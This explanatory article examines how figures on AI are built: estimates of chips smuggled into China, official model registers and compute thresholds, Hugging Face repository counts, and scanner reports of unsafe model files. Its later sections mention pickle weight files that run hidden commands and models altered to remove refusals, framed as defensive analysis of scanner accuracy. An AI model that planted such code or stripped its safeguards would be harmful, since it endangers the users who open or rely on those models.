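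Epoch AI reduces the known cases before scaling them up. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes off about another 20% for inaccurate reporting. A rough version, with the midpoint of each range, looks like this:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, midpoint of 70,000 and 141,000 | 106,000 |
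| Megaspeed, midpoint of 0 and 111,000 | 55,000 |
| The other ten cases | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,000 |
| After subtracting 20% for inaccurate reporting | 153,000 |

The choice of detection rate then makes an enormous difference:

| Detection rate | All allegations taken as true | After the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e | 610,000 H100e |
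| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

At 25%, the discounted figure of 610,000 is reasonably close to Epoch AI's 530,000. The midpoints are approximate, and somewhat more scepticism about Megaspeed or Supermicro would eliminate the difference.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its central value partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because, like chip smuggling, they leave financial records. It also points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, since one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Both arguments make sense, but they don't show whether the rate is 15% or 50%, and the estimated total would be more than three times as large at 15% as at 50%.

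Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the rate. Its main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the actual model. If the model draws the rate from a lognormal distribution, as it does for the number of sellers, the median is the square root of the product of the two bounds, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but about 28% for 10% and 80%. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate. In the rough version above, a rate of 60% gives about 255,000 H100e, compared with 190,000 at 80%.

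A more serious problem is that large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. Someone who buys billions of dollars' worth of servers deals with manufacturers, banks and data centres, any of which may notice something odd. Suppose investigators eventually detect half of the chips in large schemes but only a tenth of those in small ones. The discounted figures for Supermicro and Megaspeed, about 129,000 H100e together, would then double to 258,000, and the 24,000 from the other ten cases would grow to 240,000. The total would be about 500,000, which is lower than with a uniform rate of 25%. Small schemes would account for almost half of that total, though they account for only a sixth of the known computing power.

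However, even very large schemes can escape notice for a long time. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already running when Supermicro conducted an internal review in 2024. The review examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, Gerut reports.

### What a new case does to the total

Investigators keep finding cases, but a new case does not necessarily raise the existing estimate, which already allows for undetected smuggling. In October 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, according to Constantin. With the same price and mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, that would be about 17,000 H100e. If the servers arrived before 2026, however, Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 already allows for them as undetected smuggling, and moving them to the detected part might not change the total.

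A new case should raise the total only if it is larger than the estimator expected, or if it suggests that investigators had been missing more than expected. The Supermicro indictment surprised ChinaTalk, which raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The increase of 72,000 is about half of the 141,000 H100e that the company in Southeast Asia bought. Adding less than the full amount was sensible, but a 30% jump after one news story shows how little evidence supported the original figure. ChinaTalk itself warns readers not to take the results as gospel.

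### Counting sellers and their stock

Epoch AI bases a second estimate on dealers inside China, who sell smuggled chips fairly openly. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it uses Grunewald and Fist's range of 38 to 150 dealers, and for 2025 it uses a wider range of 20 to 200 because there was less reporting. For April to July 2025, when the H20 was unavailable, it allows for much larger dealers because the Financial Times had found one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

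Some companies arrange their own imports instead of buying from dealers. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scales up its estimate of dealer sales to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The number of dealers comes from journalists. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and talked to 11 of them. The two newspapers probably found many of the same businesses, so adding their counts would count those businesses twice.

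Sales between dealers can also inflate the result. If one dealer sells 300 chips to another, who sells them to a university, their combined sales are 600 chips although only 300 entered the country.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites for advertisements, and the stock they found there is a good example of how double counting can arise. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Some of the sellers on one of the sites said how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives:

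57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

The claim that 132 listings imply about 100,000 smuggled H100s depends on every listing representing a separate stock of chips. But a dealer can advertise in several shops, and several brokers can advertise chips that they would all buy from the same wholesaler. If a wholesaler has 1,200 chips and three brokers each offer all of them, the calculation gives 3,600. If sellers advertised each stock twice on average, the estimate would fall to about 50,000.

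Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that some sellers run several storefronts and that some listings are probably fake. The averages are also doubtful, because sellers with a lot of stock have more reason to mention it. These problems would make the estimate too high, but the largest deals probably never appear on a public website, which would make it too low.

The 100,000 figure also covers chips on sale in December 2024, whereas the 140,000 estimate covers the whole year, and the two don't fit together very well. At 140,000 sales a year, 100,000 chips would take more than eight months to sell. Dealers have good reason to sell faster than that, because the chips are expensive and lose value whenever Nvidia releases a new one. Buyers in 2024 typically waited weeks for delivery, which suggests that many dealers ordered chips only once they had a customer. Either sales were much higher than 140,000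 or, more likely, many of the advertised chips were listed more than once or did not exist. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and the listings are convincing evidence of that.

### Blending the two methods

Epoch AI combines its case-based estimate (median 530,000) with its seller-based estimate (median 700,000), giving more weight to the case-based one. The combined median is 660,000, although a weighted average of the two medians that favours the cases should be below 615,000.

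This happens because Epoch AI averages the two methods' simulated results in pairs before taking the median. Both sets of results include some extremely high values, which pull the averages up. Suppose each method produces 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million with equal probability, giving each a median of 500,000. The nine equally likely pairs then have averages from 300,000 to 1 million, with a median of 650,000.

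Averaging also narrows the interval, because the result is extreme only if both methods give an extreme value. In the example, the chance of a result as high as 1 million falls from one in three to one in nine. Epoch AI mentions both effects. The narrowing is justified to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods share several cases and some press reports.

A more cautious approach is to treat the methods as competing estimates and draw each simulated result from only one of them. The median would hardly change, falling between 530,000 and 700,000. The lower end of the interval would drop to around 200,000, and the upper end would be between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

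The published lower bound of 290,000 is close to the 282,000 H100e in the list of known cases, but it is not a count of proven smuggling. Epoch AI says the total of the allegations is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because some allegations may be false and many cases are probably missing.

### A share of what?

Epoch AI describes the 660,000 H100e as about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. It is also about as much as xAI had at the end of 2025.

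ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China is itself an estimate, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It consists of 460,000 H100e of lawful foreign purchases, the 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and just over a million rented abroad. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling with Epoch AI's makes it possible to compare several denominators:

| Compared with | H100e | Smuggled chips (660,000) as a percentage |
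|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 3% |
| All computing power available to Chinese companies, including rented chips | 3.05 million | 22% |
| Chips inside China | 2.02 million | 33% |
| China's lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 143% |

These figures can all be accurate because they compare the same smuggled chips with different totals. The total inside China is the best comparison for judging how much smuggling has added to the country's own data centres. The total should also include rented chips when judging how much smuggling has added to the capacity of Chinese AI companies. Comparing smuggled chips with lawful imports gives the largest share, but it leaves out the chips China makes itself, which are its largest domestic source.

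The smuggled share also depends on the type of work. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power that China acquired in 2024 for training models, but only 6% of what it acquired for running them. Both figures count the same chips, but the share is lower for running models because China also bought large numbers of H20s, which are particularly good at that.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate of China's total the day after the first, by a different analyst who worked independently. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do, such as answering chatbot questions and training new models. The analyst calculates that this work needs at least 558,000 H100e. He then assumes that only about 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training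 runs or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

The supply-side total, which the second article quotes as 2.7 million, is almost the same. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, so they did not adjust them to match. But the agreement depends on the estimate that 20% of the chips were working, which comes from conversations and figures that others have proposed. The same calculation would give 1.9 million if 30% were working and 5.6 million if 10% were.

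The demand-side estimate cannot be used to check the amount of smuggling. Without smuggled chips, the supply-side total would be about 2.4 million H100e, which would match the demand-side calculation just as well if 23% of the chips were working instead of 20%.

A reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article suggested another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a million billion operations per second. The figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. Because it is unclear which precision the figure refers to and which chips officials counted, it can't confirm or rule out ChinaTalk's estimate.

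### Nvidia's objections

In response to reports of smuggling, Nvidia has said that it requires its customers and partners to follow the export rules, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", as Grunewald and Fist quote it. They reply that a chip often passes through several distributors after Nvidia sells it, so the company has a limited view of where it goes. The law also gives exporters little reason to look harder, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. The guilty pleas show that some buyers did not follow the rules, despite Nvidia's requirement.

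Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia also argues diverted servers are often useful only for a short time, because they get no official support or software updates. This objection is stronger, but it concerns the chips' usefulness more than their number. ChinaTalk partly accepts it. It doubts that Chinese companies can easily use smuggled chips in very large clusters without Nvidia's help, and says it is still unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

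Failures would have to be very common to change the total much. If a tenth of the smuggled chips broke down each year and nobody repaired them, about 15% of the chips that arrived in mid-2024 would have failed by the end of 2025, along with about 5% of those that arrived in mid-2025. Applying these losses to Epoch AI's yearly figures would remove about 50,000 H100e from the 660,000. Using a detection rate of 20% instead of 25% would raise the estimate by more than that.

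## Official registers and lists of models above a threshold

Several governments require companies to report AI models or the services built on them, but the requirements differ between the EU, China and the United States. The meaning of an official count therefore depends on the law behind it, even though the count may look more reliable than an estimate of smuggled chips.

### What goes into a register

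*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep registers of the most capable AI models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and report its size, the computation and data used to train it, its security measures, and any safety test results. They would review each entry twice a year. Companies that failed to register would pay a fine based on their turnover, and businesses using a model would have to check that it was registered.

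The proposal includes no licence, so listing a model would neither approve it nor mark it as harmful. McKernon and colleagues compare it with the EU's register of chemicals, which covers any substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Because that threshold is based on quantity, the number of substances on the register doesn't measure how many poisons there are in Europe.

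The proposed threshold was just above the most capable models of the time, to exclude thousands of low-risk models, so the register would have been empty at first. Developers could also group similar models into families and keep full details only for the strongest ones, so there would be fewer detailed entries than models.

The registers that already existed in 2024 were narrower. New York City had been listing the algorithms its agencies use since 2019. The EU was planning a database of "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in areas such as policing, education and migration. A high-risk system can run on a very small model, so that database is largely unrelated to the EU's separate list of the most powerful models.

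### The EU's unpublished list

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in a stricter category, models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risk as the risk that the most advanced models of the day will cause large-scale harm, for example by making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

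*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold or they learn that it will. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate models as posing systemic risk even if nobody has reported them or they are below the threshold.

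The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published a list as of late 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many models developers have reported to it.

### China's two lists

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes its counts every two months. Its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 generative AI services filed nationally and 955 applications registered locally by 31 October 2026.

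A company must go through one of these procedures if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An application that only uses a model someone else has already filed goes on the local list. If a developer files a chatbot and 30 other companies build applications on its model, the two lists could have 31 entries for one model. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the totals therefore do not equal the number of models developed or the number of companies.

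Officials don't always make this distinction. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) calls the city's more than 200 filings "registered large models" and puts them at 30% of the national total.

The lists have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August 2026. The additions from January to April come from two notices in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the second covering March and April. Subtraction gives the figures for 2024 and for May and June 2026.

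| Period | New filings | New local registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

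These are running totals of completed procedures, so they would equal the number of services in operation only if no listed service had ever closed.

### American thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model was above this threshold, although several already exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

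California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a model above that threshold, but it does not create a state list of models. Someone could compile an unofficial list from the developers' reports. Illinois' governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

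### Estimating the computation behind an undisclosed model

Without official lists, outsiders have to work out for themselves which models are above a threshold. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. If the model's size and the amount of training data are known, the usual approximation is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

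Huawei's Pangu Ultra is a convenient example because it is so close to the EU threshold. Huawei reported 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 7% above the threshold. If Huawei had kept the number of tokens secret and analysts had guessed between 10 and 20 trillion, their estimates would have ranged from 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25, and they could not have known whether the model was above the threshold.

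Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developer reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. An analyst who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

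If the size or the data is unknown, analysts can start from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A company that trains a model on 10,000 of them for 30 days at 40% utilisation uses 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, again just above the threshold. If the analyst knows only that there were 8,000 to 12,000 chips and that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the estimate ranges from 0.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

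When developers disclose none of this, Epoch AI estimates a model's training computation from its scores on standard tests. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose training computation is known, then reads the unknown model's computation off the curve. To check the method, it hid the known figures one at a time and estimated each one. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure of 0.79 × 10^25 is below it.

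### How many models are above 10^25

By June 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, which it estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. It searched new releases from large developers, the top of test rankings, and popular downloads. The count excludes models that companies kept entirely private.

Epoch AI calls nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. It could not rule out another 22 models, so the number of known models above the threshold might have been as high as 55. Some classifications also depended on a single assumption. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's computation, which would be 0.84 × 10^25. Epoch AI included the model anyway, because it outperformed an earlier model from the same company that had used 10^25.

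The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B, but it lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 separately. It thinks o1 probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts the same original training run twice.

The choice of threshold matters far more than any of this. The table shows Epoch AI's counts for mid-2025. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported the figures for 10^23 that July.

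| Threshold | Models identified | Further possible models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 201 | 126 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 22 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2, of which one is speculative | Several with no numerical estimate |

In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP still had nothing released after mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. The number must have grown a lot since then. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If the first projection is right, adding those 30 models to the 2025 list, minus the two already on it, gives roughly 60 models above 10^25. That total leaves out every model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP released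 since mid-2025.

Counts of models above low thresholds are probably the least complete. As a threshold falls further behind the leading models, developers and researchers pay less attention to the models just above it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public.

### Does more computation mean more danger?

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but crossing the threshold doesn't prove that it does. A headline calling a list of such models "dangerous AI models" would therefore be only partly supported by the law.

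The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses using computation as an "initial filter" to select models for closer scrutiny. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says regulators rely on such thresholds mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer can calculate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. More computation also tends to make models more capable. McKernon and colleagues thought in 2024 that direct tests of capability were not yet good enough to replace computation as the measure.

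Suppose 100 models are above a threshold and 5,000 are below it, and that ten of the large models and two of the small ones are dangerous. A regulator that tested only the large models would examine about 2% of all models and find ten of the 12 dangerous ones. The threshold would be a very good filter, even though 90% of the models it selected would be harmless. It would be useless if the regulator never tested those models, and it would miss the two small dangerous ones even if the regulator did.

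Critics say real filters are much worse than this because computation tracks risk poorly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. In its developer's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took more than ten times as much computation to train. Models can also improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small models that work this way, are probably all below 10^25.

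The threshold can also miss dangerous specialised models. McKernon and colleagues warn that AI for fields such as biotechnology can pose great risks at a small scale, and Epoch AI found no biology model above 10^25. GPT-4, released in 2023, will always be above the threshold however far newer models surpass it, which fits poorly with a definition of systemic risk based on the most advanced models of the day.

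The AI Act allows for these errors. The European Commission can designate a small but dangerous model, a developer can contest the classification of a large but harmless one, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. These provisions answer most of the criticism on paper, but the Commission has been slow to adjust the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi found in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

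A threshold of 10^25 is still a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, though it will become less selective as more models pass it. Whether a particular model passes it is only weak evidence of how dangerous that model is, and the number of models above it is a poor estimate of how many are dangerous.

### Models missing from a register

A model can be lawfully absent from a register for many reasons. In the EU, the most important at the moment is probably age. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline covers nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list that are on sale in Europe.

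Suppose the Commission published a list of six models, and a journalist knew of 40 models above 10^25. The other 34 might look like violations, but the journalist would first have to check why each one was missing:

| Reason for absence | Models |
|---|---|
| On the EU market before August 2025, deadline not yet reached | 26 |
| Never offered in the EU | 4 |
| Passed the threshold less than two weeks ago | 2 |
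| Commission accepted the developer's argument for an exception | 1 |
| No explanation found | 1 |

Only the last model is a possible breach, and it may be below the threshold because estimates of computation are so uncertain.

China's lists leave out much of the country's AI. A company that builds a model only for its own staff does not have to file it, because the rules apply to services for the public. An application built on somebody else's filed model should be on the local list, so a search of the national list alone will miss it. The regulator requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use, which can then be checked against the lists.

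A model's absence from a register doesn't prove that its developer followed the rules. Registers depend on developers reporting their own models, and McKernon and colleagues point out that developers have reasons not to, such as saving time and avoiding further regulation. It is therefore worth asking the developer of an unregistered model whether any exemption applies.

### What a growing register shows

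China's filings rose by two-thirds in the first ten months of 2026, and local registrations more than doubled. Each new entry records that a company completed a legal procedure, so the rise is mostly evidence of more services, better compliance or both. New kinds of service also add entries. Seven of the filings in July and August were for AI that runs on mobile phones. The autumn batch included one service that imitates human interaction, a type for which China had introduced special rules in July.

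China counts violations separately. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products by July 2026, over six times the number of entries on both lists in October. Even the campaign's total depends as much on how hard officials were looking as on how many companies were breaking the rules.

The European list may grow sharply in August 2027, the deadline for older models. In the example above, adding the 26 older models would take the list from six to 32, although developers had trained all of them at least two years earlier. By contrast, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have cut Epoch AI's mid-2025 list from 33 models to two, plus any without a numerical estimate that met the new threshold.

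The EU AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Those requests are better evidence of possible breaches than the length of any register, but the AI Office uses them before it opens formal proceedings, and it may find that some of the companies complied.

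## Repository counts and automated scans

An official register contains only the models that developers have reported. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, lists more because anyone can upload one. It grew from 2.43 million entries in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm.

Each entry on Hugging Face is a repository, and many repositories hold copies or variants of the same model. Writers usually call these entries models. For example, Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that the number of models on the site has passed two million. Official statistics can have the same problem. The OECD's methodological note *Hugging Face* explains that the organisation retrieves its data through the site's programming interface.

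### What one entry holds

A repository is a folder of files with a history of every change. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) describes how owners can add a model card, which is a page about the model, and tags for details such as its task. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that about a third of Hugging Face's 1.86 million repositories had no model card.

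A developer who releases a model in five sizes often creates five repositories. A hobbyist can put several compressed versions of one model in a single repository, and an owner can create a repository and never upload working weights. The repository count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of models in any particular group, but across the whole site it is certainly much higher.

### One model and its 146 descendants

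Laufer and colleagues traced the descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM published for download, and found 18 models made directly from it. Five were fine-tunes, which are copies trained further, for example to answer legal questions. The other 13 were quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory and can run on an ordinary computer.

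Two of the five fine-tunes had descendants, and the remaining 128 models in the family came from those two. The tree covered five generations at the time. Families like this can also include adapters, which are small files of changes that work only with the parent model, and merges, which combine the weights of two or more models.

Granite 3.1 is one model if we count only what IBM trained, and 147 if we count repositories. Excluding only the 13 direct quantised versions leaves 134 repositories.

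The tree shows only the relationships that uploaders declared. If someone copies a Granite file to another account and doesn't name the parent, the copy looks like an unrelated model. The researchers found about 191,000 declared fine-tuning links across the site, or roughly one for every ten repositories. The other nine-tenths include original models, but also adapters, compressed versions and copies with no declared parent.

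Published counts of derivatives depend heavily on such choices. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in a report quoted by Constellation Research. That same week in August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba may have included derivatives on other websites or undeclared copies. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, uses a stricter definition. It counts only derivatives that name a parent on its list of about 1,500 models and have more than five downloads, and it excludes re-uploads in formats for home computers.

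Hugging Face also found that people were adding 180 to 210 derivatives of the Qwen model family a day. Over seven months, that comes to around 40,000 repositories, or about 8% of the site's growth.

### Downloads and stored bytes

theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Even these shares depend on the method. A few months earlier, Hugging Face (2026) put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at about half. If the site had two million repositories then, and none of those added later reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 66%. The two figures must therefore come from different methods or data, so the difference between them is not evidence that people had stopped downloading models.

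Download counts also do not measure how many people use a model. Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that Hugging Face publishes downloads per repository, not per person. A company that starts a new cloud machine every hour may download the same model 24 times a day, while a cloud provider can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

Small components can top the download rankings. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that the most downloaded model in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. It is a tiny model that turns sentences into numbers for search software, and programs often fetch it automatically.

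Download totals from different sources can be hard to reconcile. Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months for its own models. *The ATOM Report* counted about the same number over more than two years for all the 1,500 models it covers, which come from many developers. Growth in 2026 may explain part of the discrepancy, but the two sources probably count different things.

Stored bytes are a more physical measure, but they don't show how many models there are either. The size of a model's weights is roughly:

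bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8.1 billion weights takes up 16.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A repository containing 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions of the model takes up about 23 gigabytes, more than the original, although nobody has trained anything new. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, measures size by adding up all the files in a repository, so it would record this one as 23 gigabytes.

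Storage allowances are even less useful for counting model weights. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes, enough for about 120,000 copies of the 16.2-gigabyte model. But this is a limit on what Ai2 may store, and the institute also uses the space for training data and snapshots of the same model taken during training.

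### Changed licences

The licence tags offer some evidence of illicit copies. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. When uploaders replaced it, they most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which have no such provisions.

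Some of these changes are probably breaches, since a person who fine-tunes a model can't normally cancel its owner's conditions. But the 48,000 also include changes that the parent's licence allowed and others that made the terms stricter. In some cases, the uploader may have picked the wrong tag but included the right terms in the folder. The count also leaves out anyone who kept the correct tag but used the model in a way the licence forbids.

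### Hostile files, altered models and dangerous models

A headline about "unsafe models" on Hugging Face can refer to hostile code in a file, to a model that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests, or to a model that could help to cause serious harm. These properties are largely unrelated, as three invented repositories show:

| Repository | Hostile code | Altered to refuse less | Dangerous capability |
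|---|---|---|---|
| A film-review classifier that steals passwords when opened | Yes | No | No |
| A small chat model with its refusals removed | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A powerful, unaltered model that can break into hospital networks unaided | No | No | Yes |

A scanner for hostile code should flag only the first, and a search for words like "uncensored" would probably find only the second. Neither would find the third, which is the most dangerous.

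### What file scanners flag

Model weight files can carry hostile code because some file formats can contain commands as well as numbers. Opening a file in one such format, Python's pickle, can run any commands in it, so Hugging Face scans uploads and shows warnings. But Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A developer may have included it just to set up an unusual model.

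The most widely available figures come from Protect AI, a security company that partners with Hugging Face to scan the site. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

The 352,000 figure is a count of issues, about seven for each flagged model. A report of 352,000 malicious models would be almost seven times too high even if every flag were correct. The 51,700 flagged models are about 3.7% of the repositories, and some files labeled "suspicious" may turn out to be harmless.

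An earlier scan by Protect AI found 3,354 models, out of more than 400,000, that used functions able to run arbitrary code. PointGuard AI's *Hugging Face Has Become a Malware Magnet* later cited a Forbes report of "over 3,000 instances of malicious models". It is unclear whether the two figures have the same origin. If they do, someone described the models as malicious when the scan had shown only that they could run arbitrary code.

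JFrog (2025), a rival security company, announced that its scanner "eliminates more than 96% of false positives" that other scanners produce on Hugging Face. This figure is a share of the false positives, not of all flagged models, so it doesn't show how many flagged models are harmless. Suppose the other scanners flag 1,000 models. If 200 of these are false positives, removing 96% of them clears 192 models, and if 990 are, it clears about 950. JFrog's claim would be accurate in both cases, although 80% of the flags are correct in the first and only 1% in the second.

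JFrog gives an example of a false positive, a harmless test model marked "Unsafe". It also found 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, so a model without a warning is not necessarily safe. Both companies sell scanners, so Protect AI benefits if the threat looks large and JFrog benefits if other scanners look unreliable. An independent check of a random sample of the flagged files would therefore be useful.

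### How many flags are correct

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false positives if hostile files are rare. The share of its flags that are correct depends on three quantities:

share correct = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prevalence, the share of repositories that contain hostile code. The sensitivity, s, is the share of hostile repositories that the scanner flags, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

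Suppose 1 repository in 10,000 is hostile, and a scanner catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million repositories, 100 are hostile, and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

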